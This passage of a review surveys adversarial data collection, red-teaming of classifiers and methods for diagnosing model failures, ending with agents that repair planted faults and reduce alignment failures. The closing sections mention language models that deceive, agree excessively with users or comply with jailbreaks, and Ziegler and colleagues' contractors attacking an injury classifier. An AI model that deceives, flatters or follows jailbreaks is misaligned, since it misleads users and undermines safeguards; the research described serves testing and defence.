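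The last step is to retrain the model on everything collected so far and give the workers the new version. The training data includes statements that the model got right, but the test data consists only of confirmed failures.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

Counterfactual editing doesn't require a model in the loop. For the same ferry passage, the statement "The ferry runs in March" is definitely correct. If an editor changes "March" to "January", the statement becomes definitely incorrect. Only that word differs between the two versions, so no other word can explain the change in label. For the cow detector, the equivalent edit would replace the cow with a horse and leave the grass unchanged.

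For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people edited each of about 1,670 NLI examples in four ways, two that changed the passage and two that changed the statement. This gave 8,300 examples, including the originals. A model trained on them scored 67.1% on edited test examples, higher than models trained on 8,300 ordinary examples (55.4%) or 500,000 ordinary examples (64.3%). On ordinary test examples, it scored 73.5%, lower than the other two models (77.8% and 90.4%).

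Editing also weakened a well-known shortcut, guessing the label from the statement without using the passage. After ordinary training, a model that saw only the statement still scored 69% on a standard test. After training on the originals and the edits together, it scored 44%, because the same statement now appeared with different passages under different labels, so its wording was little help in predicting the label.

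The weakness of the method is that it treats everything the editor leaves alone as irrelevant. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) sets this out mathematically. It splits an example into robust features x_r, which bear on the label, and spurious features x_s, and treats an edit as a shift:

(x_r, x_s) → (x_r + z_r, x_s + z_s)

An ideal edit flips the label and leaves the spurious features unchanged (z_s = 0), so they no longer predict the label. But most examples have several robust features, and an editor looking for the smallest change will usually alter only one or two.

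Suppose a dataset contains 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, and "arrived hot" appears in 80 of the positive ones and 20 of the negative ones. An editor changes "The soup was superb and arrived hot" to "The soup was disgusting and arrived hot", and edits every other review in the same way, swapping only the adjective. This adds 100 negative reviews, 80 of which contain the phrase, and 100 positive ones, 20 of which do. In the combined data, the phrase appears in 100 of 200 positive reviews and 100 of 200 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts whether a review is positive. Hot food is a good reason to like a restaurant, but the edits have removed it as evidence just as they would have removed an irrelevant cue. A model trained on this data will then struggle with reviews that complain about cold soup without using a word like "disgusting".

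One answer is to allow larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews to express the opposite sentiment while still resembling the originals. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, and in some settings did better than training on edits made by people. This fits the theory, since a looser rewrite changes more of the robust features at once. But it can also change spurious features, which gives up some of the method's main advantage.

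### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues collected about 163,000 training examples over three rounds, with workers facing a stronger model in each round. From the second round on, the system picked at random from several versions of the model so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of just one. The third round added news, fiction, transcripts of trials and debates, and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages.

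The models became harder to fool. Checkers confirmed a failure on 18.3% of examples in the first round and 8.1% in the second, and the average time per confirmed failure rose from 199 to 355 seconds. In the third round, the rate was 8.6% overall and 6.9% on Wikipedia passages.

Training on all three rounds raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong language model at the time, from 32.8% to 53.7% on the adversarial test sets, where guessing gives 33%. Its accuracy on two standard collections barely changed. When the researchers replaced some ordinary training examples with adversarial ones without changing the total, accuracy rose by 25 points on the first round's development set, 18 on the second's and 9 on the third's, so the gain did not come from having more data.

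Two other results from Nie and colleagues make the improvement look narrower. A model that saw only the statements scored 46.3% on the second round's test and 42.8% on the third's, while the full model, which also saw the passages, scored 48.9% and 44.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the difficulty of the tests, but the gaps also suggest that on those rounds the model had learned little that required reading the passage.

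They also used stress tests from other researchers, each aimed at one weakness. Training with the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and by four or five points on antonyms, but hardly changed it on negation or misleading word overlap. Numbers and quantities featured in 38% of the first round's development examples and 32% of the second's, so the model seems to have improved most on something people often chose to write about. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later coded all three development sets by hand for type of reasoning in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, to show which types are hardest for models.

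### A randomised comparison

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised study of whether people produce better training data when they try to fool a model than when they are simply asked to write questions. A before-and-after comparison cannot show this. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and involved 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions.

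Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about the passage and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups drew on the same pool of passages and earned a base pay of 75 cents per passage. Writers trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay.

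To build comparable training sets, the researchers took every passage for which at least one of the five questions had fooled the model and counted how many had. For example, if three had, they put those three questions into one set, three of the five chosen at random into another, and three of the standard group's questions about the same passage into a third. For BERT, each set had about 11,300 questions. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer after training on each set. The first results column is for an earlier adversarial test, and the others are for collections from other sources.

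| Training questions | Adversarial test | Biomedical (BioASQ) | News (NewsQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Numerical (DROP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 34.1 |
| Random ones from writers trying to fool BERT | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Standard | 12.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the adversarial test but mostly hurt them elsewhere, except on DROP, which is itself an adversarial dataset. When the researchers trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, standard questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them. Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones narrowed the differences, and adversarial data then did about as well as standard data on more of the datasets.

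The middle row is perhaps the most useful. On all four outside collections, the random selection did better than the questions that had fooled BERT. A team that pays for adversarial writing and discards everything the model answered correctly apparently loses some of its best material.

Writers are paid to find failures quickly, so they seem to stop asking the kinds of questions the model answers well. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, the standard group asked 148 "when" questions and 220 "who" questions, while the set of questions that fooled BERT had only 50 "when" questions and 159 "who" questions. Writers had probably noticed that BERT was good at finding dates and names. A model trained only on its predecessor's failures therefore gets little practice at ordinary questions about dates and names, which people often ask. A few writers also ignored the instructions and asked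 about the passage as a piece of text, for instance which number was one digit less than the largest number in it.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking writers to edit an existing question until the model fails. This would combine the two methods and keep the mix of topics closer to the original. They also note that, in earlier studies, models trained on counterfactually edited examples generalised better to other sources.

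### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The randomised study collected its data in a single round, against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argued that the method is meant to run over many rounds. If the model improves after each round, the old tricks stop working and writers have to find new ones. Eventually, their examples might cover most of the task.

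Running many rounds on English text in general would take years, so Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the childhood of Michael Faraday. Three separate groups of 104 to 121 crowdworkers wrote statements that did or didn't follow from the paragraphs. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and a round took about a day.

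For the test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs. They tried to make the statements varied and challenging but had no model to fool. Crowdworkers labelled 93.2% of the statements correctly.

The standard data gave the highest accuracy over the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off while the adversarial data kept improving the model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the group with the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. Its best accuracy was 84.4%, well below people's. Results with data from the group with the fixed opponent fell between the two. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, but Wallace and colleagues judge that a smaller number of them was still better value.

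The writers facing a changing model also wrote longer statements, averaging 12.1 words compared with 10.1 from the group without a model, and used more complex syntax and a wider vocabulary. Their wording contained fewer clues to the correct label. A model that saw only the statements could correctly label 69.7% of them, compared with 75.4% of the standard group's.

This is good evidence that persisting with the method improves robustness, but only of a limited kind. The test statements were new, but they were about the same paragraphs the model had trained on, each with about 700 training examples. When Wallace and colleagues tested the three final models on two outside collections, all three scored about the same as the model they had started from. The researchers hope that running the method on many more texts would produce a model that is robust in general, but they could not test this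 with only ten paragraphs.

### Why the studies disagree

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, found a clear benefit where Kaushik and colleagues had mostly found harm. They collected 2,000 standard and 2,000 adversarial questions and trained ELECTRA on each set. On outside collections from the same family that Kaushik and colleagues had used, the adversarial questions gave a score of 58.8 and the standard ones 52.0. (The score measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the right one, with 100 for a perfect match.)

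Part of the explanation may be that "adversarial" describes different data in the two studies. In the randomised study, the passages in the BERT training set had an average of 3.3 questions out of five that fooled the model. Bartolo and colleagues used a model already trained on earlier adversarial questions, and writers fooled it only 1.86% of the time. They also kept the questions that failed to fool it, so most of their data came from people who were trying hard and failing. This might make the questions varied and demanding without biasing them towards one model's weak spots. The better results for randomly chosen questions in the table above fit this explanation.

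The effect of dataset size is less clear. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it, because the examples are more diverse. Wallace and colleagues found that standard data was better at first and adversarial data only later. The studies used different tasks, models and tests, and no one has properly tested the two explanations against each other.

The choice of test probably matters most. Training on adversarial data has fairly consistently improved results on other adversarial data. It also helped on expert-written statements about familiar paragraphs after enough rounds, but results on data from other sources are mixed. A good result on an adversarial test shows that a model is harder to fool in the ways the test's writers tried. As Kaushik and colleagues point out, no method can make a model robust to every possible shift without some assumption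 about what stays the same. So a hospital that expects careless typing and a forum that expects deliberate evasion should use different tests to choose their training data.

Examples written to fool one model can also fail to fool later ones. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites SWAG, a collection that used models to pick difficult examples. SWAG fooled most models when it came out, but BERT more or less solved it soon afterwards. For this reason, the makers of contrast sets, another kind of test, deliberately kept models out of the process. Training data seems to stay useful longer than test data. Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on their three sets, and it reached 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the data written against a fixed model and 85.8% with the data written against a changing one.

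### Giving writers an assistant

Writers facing a strong model spend most of their time on questions that the model answers correctly. Bartolo and colleagues tried to reduce this wasted time with a generative annotation assistant, a second language model that suggests questions. The writer highlights an answer in the passage, the assistant proposes a matching question, and the writer can accept it, rewrite it or request another. In some versions, the assistant also proposed the answer. The study had 20 versions of the set-up, including two baselines without an assistant, and collected 2,000 checked questions from each. In total, 1,931 workers took part.

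The table compares the two baselines with the assisted version that found failures fastest. Its assistant was trained on earlier adversarial questions, offered the suggestions that the target model handled worst, and also proposed answers.

| How people wrote | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled the model | Minutes per confirmed failure | Score on hardest adversarial test | Score on outside collections |
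|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial with assistant | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The assistant cut the time per confirmed failure to about a seventh, which saves a lot of time when testing a model. Again, though, training on questions that fooled the model more often did not prepare it better for unfamiliar text. The assisted questions raised the score on the hardest adversarial test but lowered it on the outside collections. None of the 15 assisted adversarial versions beat the unassisted writers' 58.8 on those collections, though one reached 58.4.

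An assistant also helped people who weren't trying to fool a model. When its suggestions were chosen only for their likelihood, the time per standard question fell from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds, and the score on outside datasets rose slightly, from 52.0 to 53.6.

### Failures too rare to count

All of these experiments measure average accuracy on some test. For some uses a single failure is too many, so developers need to find and remove failures that almost never happen. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with a deliberately harmless task. One language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character got hurt.

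Contractors attacked the classifier in stages, and the researchers retrained it after each. First, people wrote failing examples unaided. Then a language model paraphrased these examples. Finally, people used a tool that suggested changes to the wording. Other contractors labelled all the results.

The final classifier was harder to fool. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 44 minutes to find a failure, compared with 20 for the original classifier. With the tool, they needed 26 minutes, compared with 13. The 44-minute average is rough, with a margin of error from 31 to 67 minutes. Examples that had fooled earlier versions often no longer fooled the final one. The researchers also judged the remaining failures to be milder, more often implying an injury than describing one, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

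The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three retrained versions missed two or three. The miss rate was low mainly because the threshold was very strict, which also made the classifier block about a quarter of the harmless continuations. This was a minor problem here because the story model could always write another sentence, but a hospital could not so easily discard a quarter of its healthy patients' scans.

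The test was also so small that a retrained classifier could have been several times safer without the difference showing. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but with so few misses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. Detecting a halving of such a rate would take many times more labelled examples, so the researchers also measured how long people took to find a failure.

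Time to failure is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on who is looking. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while researchers on the team, who used the same tool but had different ideas about where to look, found more blatant failures. So even if contractors need twice as long to find a failure, a skilled and determined person might not. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the contractors' writing habits, which would slow them down without making it any better at recognising injuries.

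### People and programs as adversaries

A program can try thousands of inputs while a person types one. But with free text it usually has no automatic way of knowing that the model's answer is wrong, which is one of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for using people. Their paraphrasing step shows the problem. The language model turned about 1,500 human-written examples into 12,500 new ones, but when people labelled them, only 21% contained an injury, compared with 46% of the human-written set. Most of what had looked like a cheap supply of failures consisted of sentences that the classifier was right to let through. (Whether machine-made adversarial text even looks natural to readers is a separate difficulty.)

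Programs also search more narrowly than people. Wallace and colleagues note that automatic methods tend to vary one thing, such as phrasing or syntax, while people can draw on anything they know. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to act as the adversary but did not succeed. In these studies, people and programs got the best results by working together, with the program making suggestions and the person judging them.

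All of this work dates from 2019 to 2022, its models are tiny compared with the language models of 2026, and some of it is certainly out of date. In 2019, untrained crowdworkers produced a confirmed failure in nearly one of every five examples in the first round of *Adversarial NLI*. Two years later, Bartolo and colleagues' unassisted writers did so in fewer than one in fifty. The tasks differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but paying people to find failures without tools must have become less attractive since then. Ziegler and colleagues' automated adversary failed in 2022, but this is weak evidence about what a current language model could do in that role.

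The findings about incentives should last longer, because they don't depend much on the size of the model. People rewarded for each failure they find will repeat whatever worked last time, and the same reward favors repetition in an automated search. A team can counter this by updating the model often, as Wallace and colleagues did, and by keeping the attempts that failed to fool the model. It also has to set aside a test that no adversary, human or automated, helped write.

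## People looking for a model's failures

The people who wrote adversarial examples could stop as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. Someone who wants to fix the model has to keep investigating, because one wrong answer doesn't show how many others share its cause. Diagnosis takes six steps: noticing a failure, describing the pattern it belongs to, guessing the cause, testing the guess, repairing the model and checking it again.

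### From a misfiled kitchen to a repair

In this invented case, a property website uses a classifier to sort photographs by room. An employee notices that it has filed three kitchens under "laundry room". She looks through other misfiled kitchens and finds that most are narrow and hardly any have stools. The classifier may be less accurate on narrow rooms, or it may rely on stools to recognise a kitchen.

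To test the guess about stools, she takes 200 photographs of kitchens with stools that the classifier gets right and masks the stools with grey patches. It now gets 118 right. Grey patches might confuse the classifier wherever they are, so she also masks an equally large piece of wall in each original photograph, and it gets 191 right. Hiding the stools therefore causes 73 more errors than hiding some wall. She then tests the other guess, about narrowness, with photographs that separate the two features. The classifier recognises 46 of 50 narrow kitchens with stools, but only 27 of 50 wide kitchens without them, so narrowness can't be the main problem.

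The company can add kitchens without stools to the training data, or mark the stools as irrelevant and train on those rationales. The employee then checks the new version on fresh photographs, including kitchens without stools, bars with stools and ordinary rooms, in case the repair has made something else worse. She also repeats the masking test with other objects, since the classifier may have switched to another spurious feature, such as hanging lamps.

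If the employee had settled on "narrow kitchens", the company might have bought a thousand photographs of narrow kitchens, many of them with stools, without fixing the fault. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, describe the same risk for a self-driving car company that wrongly concludes its model misses stop signs in snow. The company could waste money collecting snowy photographs, and training on them could make the model worse elsewhere.

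### Searching for confident mistakes

The employee was lucky to have the misfiled photographs in front of her. Unknown unknowns, the mistakes a model makes confidently, are hard to find because teams with limited time tend to check the answers the model is unsure about.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) turned the search for a classifier's errors into a game. People looked for web pages that the classifier would get wrong, such as hate speech it would pass as harmless, and earned more if it was confident in its wrong answer. They found many more confident errors than standard checks did. These errors also seemed to fall into coherent groups of pages that the classifier had missed entirely, so they were worth describing and repairing as groups.

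Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, search a fixed collection of data instead. An algorithm groups the cases by their similarity and the model's confidence, then picks some from each group for a person to label. It increasingly favours the groups in which the person has found mistakes, but still samples the others occasionally. On the property website, it would soon pick most cases from a group of kitchens that the classifier confidently mistakes for laundry rooms. This saves effort if confident mistakes cluster together, but it can't find failures outside the collection, whereas the players of *Beat the Machine* could bring in pages from anywhere.

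People only supply labels in that method, but they could also say what the failures have in common. In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (2020), Liu, Guerra and colleagues ask people to describe patterns in a model's failures, then use a classifier to find more cases that fit. A description like "kitchens without stools" could turn up hundreds of photographs that the model may get wrong. The description still needs testing, because if it is mistaken, those photographs would be irrelevant.

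### Writing tests for language models

With text, people can write a test for a suspected weakness instead of searching for an example of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. The tester lists abilities that a model should have, such as understanding negation, and writes tests for each. Some tests have a known answer. For example, a sentiment classifier must call "The food was not good" negative. Others require the answer to stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the name of a town. A third type restricts the direction in which the answer can change, so adding "The waiter was rude" to a review must not make the classifier rate it more positively. The tester uses templates to turn each idea into hundreds of sentences.

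In the user study for CheckList, practitioners who had the method wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. But testers still have to think of a weakness before they can test for it. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* that CheckList has no mechanism for helping people discover new behaviours.

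*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, which uses a language model to propose tests for a target model. The user starts with a topic and a few examples, and the language model generates more like them. The user throws out invalid tests, marks whether the target model answered the others correctly, and sorts the results into topics. The next proposals build on this feedback. Once the user has found enough bugs, the team fixes them, for example by training the target model further, and the user resumes testing.

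Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with experts and non-experts on eight tasks. They report that it made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than the methods of the time, and that it helped people fix bugs without adding new ones. But a count of bugs doesn't measure how many separate causes they have, since fifty sentences that all fail because the model mishandles "not" need only one repair.

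AdaTest's users could tell the language model what to look for only by giving examples, and they could not see what it treated as similar. Rastogi and colleagues therefore extended it into AdaTest++, which has a box for requests in plain words, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also shows the topics covered so far as a tree, with the number of passed and failed tests in each. Users can mark an answer "not sure" and return to it later, because people's idea of a correct answer often changes as they see more cases.

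They then watched six researchers, each with more than seven years' experience studying the social effects of algorithms, look for failures in a sentiment classifier. In sessions of about an hour, the researchers spent 20 minutes starting from nothing and another 20 building on failures that others had found. They relied mainly on what they already suspected. One remembered that models handle negation badly, and another asked for religious stereotypes and sarcastic film reviews. When clearly positive and clearly negative sentences produced no failures, one researcher moved on to slightly positive ones. Another asked for negative sentences that contained positive words.

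Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into ready-made requests for less experienced users. Industry practitioners then used AdaTest++ to test a commercial sentiment classifier from Microsoft and question answering by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Together, they found failures on 26 topics, including some that earlier audits had rarely reported. The participants thought aloud as they worked, which helps show how people search but makes it hard to measure how much a tool speeds them up. A controlled comparison would therefore give stronger evidence that the additions to AdaTest help people find more failures.

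### Letting an algorithm group the errors

Test photographs are harder to create than test sentences, so tools for vision models usually start from errors the model has already made. A slice is a describable subset of the data, such as night-time photographs, on which a team can measure performance separately. A slice discovery algorithm can look for slices that nobody has labelled by grouping images that have similar representations and on which the model tends to fail. A person then looks at each group and tries to say what its images have in common.

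Researchers had mostly judged these algorithms by whether the groups looked coherent. Johnson and colleagues tested whether the descriptions people wrote were true. They trained a small vision model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran two leading algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

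The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each saw 12 groups of 20 images, without knowing how the researchers had made them, and described for each group where the model did badly. This gave 180 descriptions, three for each of 60 groups. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description and calculated

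gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that fit the description

They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. To find photographs that fit a description, they ranked candidates with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and checked up to 40 by hand. They could test only 136 of the 180 descriptions this way because the others had fewer than 15 fitting photographs.

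People's descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% when they looked through random errors, which needs no special tool. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study is small, but it shows that a good tool can help people a lot at this step.

Participants had no easy way to tell their correct descriptions from their wrong ones. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the algorithms choose images. Suppose a model finds the skis in 70% of all photographs with skis, and also in 70% of the 200 photographs where skis lean against a wall. It misses the skis in 60 of those 200, and an algorithm that looks for errors may put 20 of those 60 in one group. A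 person who sees the group will write "skis leaning against a wall", which fits every image, although the model does no worse on such photographs than on others.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this disagreement by discussing several candidate descriptions. Each description would still need to be tested on new images, as the employee's two guesses about kitchens did.

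*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that makes such tests easier. The user describes a group in words, and the tool retrieves matches from billions of web images for the user to check. Johnson and colleagues warn that most tools of this sort look for images similar to those that already support the user's guess. They recommend also retrieving counterexamples, which for the property website would be kitchens without stools that the classifier gets right.

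### Comparing the model's features with people's expectations

A slice shows where a model fails, but the person still has to guess why. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a tool that looks for visual features whose presence or absence is associated with failure. Barlow takes these features from an adversarially trained model, because people can more easily recognise what such a model's features represent. For each class of image, it selects the 20 features that are most informative about whether the model under study will fail. It then builds a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts the images into groups with higher and lower error rates.

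The person sees two numbers for each group in the tree:

error rate = errors in the group ÷ images in the group

error coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors for that class

In one example, a standard ImageNet model failed on 30.9% of photographs of purses. The error rate rose to 41.8% when a feature that seemed to represent a buckle was weak or missing. These photographs accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses, which implies that the model failed on about 21% of the others. The tool also shows the images in which the feature is strongest, heat maps of where it appears, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate it.

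To check whether people could understand these displays, Singla and colleagues first showed 1,200 of them to 312 crowdworkers, who described more than 800 of the features with reasonable ease and confidence. Then 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour with the tool, imagining that they were about to put an ImageNet model into production. Each examined two classes, one chosen because crowdworkers had found its features easy to describe and one chosen at random. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. Some features were hard to describe because they combined two things, such as sky and wires.

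The practitioners also had to say whether each feature was necessary for the task or spurious. One recognised a feature for hair and said it shouldn't count towards identifying a seat belt. Another noticed that the model did well on water jugs only if the photograph was professional or had a clean background. As a fix, they most often proposed collecting more varied data.

The practitioners liked the tool, but the study had no comparison group, and nobody tested the proposed repairs or checked the practitioners' conclusions against new images. Johnson and colleagues' participants also found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, but many of their descriptions were still wrong.

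People can judge whether a feature is necessary or spurious by comparing the features the model uses with those they expect it to use. For kitchens, they might expect a stove, a sink, worktops and a refrigerator. If the model also uses stools, those may be a spurious feature. If it doesn't use the sink, it may have failed to learn something useful. Even when the model uses a feature people expect, it may rely on it too much, as it seems to do with buckles on purses. The comparison can draw attention to a problem before anyone has seen it cause a failure.

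Its weakness is that someone must know what to expect. Most people can list the contents of a kitchen, but few can say which marks on a radiograph should count as evidence of arthritis, and even an expert may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar mark is a spurious feature or a discovery. People also have to interpret the model's features correctly. A practitioner who takes the stool feature for "wooden furniture" may decide that it is harmless. Some spurious features, such as a slight blur in the background, are hard to see.

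### Explanations when nobody knows the fault

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much finding a model's failures depends on knowing what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital prints on the image. They ask whether an explanation of the model's answers could alert her to the tag.

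To find out, they trained models with known faults. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, so that the model would learn to associate the addition with that class. They confirmed each fault with a score:

spurious score = P(the model chooses class j after the feature is added)

The score uses only images that lack the feature and that the model does not already assign to class j, the class that had the feature in training. In the kitchen example, it is the chance that pasting stools into an image of a bathroom makes the classifier output "kitchen". A model counted as faulty if it had a score above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

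In the user study, 200 people judged a model that recognises dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on spurious features. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a predefined concept, such as stripes. The third kind shows the training images that influenced the prediction most. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

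| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations they tested don't reliably expose a fault the user doesn't already suspect.

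Explanations do seem to have affected the ratings. Without a warning, people shown heat maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4, while people shown only predictions gave both a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company in a hurry might well release a model its testers are undecided about. People shown influential training images gave both models a 3, so these images made them more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

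Measurements of the explanations show why people had trouble. A heat map can highlight a tag only if the radiograph has one, so an engineer would have to look at a tagged image by chance. Even then, the map may highlight a tag that the model doesn't use. In the dog-breed test, Adebayo and colleagues compared a sound model's heat maps of tagged images with the map expected from a model that relied entirely on the tag. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.75 as high. An engineer who trusted these maps would have tried to repair a sound model. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

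Researchers disagree about how far this result extends. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation in that situation. A high score would show that an explanation contains the information needed to detect such a feature, but a person could still miss it.

For now, explanations seem more useful for checking a suspicion than for forming one. Someone who suspects that the tag is affecting the model's answers can look at heat maps of tagged images for the class that the tag goes with, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. But it may be simpler to add or remove the tag and see whether the answer changes. The researchers confirmed their own planted faults this way, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a heat map.

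### Agents that diagnose and repair

These user studies date from 2020 to 2023, and a language model can now do some of the work. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested an agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) on vision models that might have broken during a move to a new system. For instance, the new system might reverse the order of an image's colour channels, or store some of the model's weights (its internal parameters) the wrong way round. Such a model still runs and gives plausible answers, so the fault is easy to miss.

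The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, received the weights, a few hundred images and permission to run the model up to 50 times. It had to decide whether there was a fault, name it and undo it by editing the weights. In all rounds but the first, the researchers did not tell it whether anything was wrong.

Across 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and did not edit any of the 21 sound ones. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. Finding the cause was therefore the difficult part, as it was with the kitchens. The agent also tended to stop too early when a model had two faults. When a model had one scrambled layer and one reversed layer, the agent often found the scrambled layer and attributed the remaining errors to the data.

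An agent was not always necessary. After the main rounds, the researchers wrote an ordinary script that tried a list of known faults. On 48 of the same models, the script made 30 repairs and the agent made 33. The researchers then invented five kinds of fault that were not on the list. The agent repaired all 15 models with these faults, and the script repaired four. Like CheckList, the script tests only for what its authors thought of.

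However, the agent also depended on a record of the typical values inside each layer, which many vision models store during training. With this record, the agent could look for the first layer where the current values differed from the typical ones. All 12 faults that it overlooked were in models without a reliable record. When Li, Cai and colleagues supplied a record for a model that lacked one, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty versions and overlooked none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 overlooked without it.

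This experiment doesn't show that an agent could find the stool problem. The researchers had planted every fault and could undo nearly all of them exactly, and a sound version of each model existed. A classifier that learned to rely on stools never had a sound version, and the record stored during its training describes a model that already relies on them.

Other agents try to repair behaviour the model has learned. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that their agent reduced several safety failures in language models, such as excessive agreement with the user, with little human help. In August, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covers ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to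 get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks are a kind of adversarial example, so resisting them is part of robustness.

For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five tests of the behaviour. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

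share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from the three tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

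The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using a variety of tests seems to have mattered, because methods developed against a single test did not generalise.

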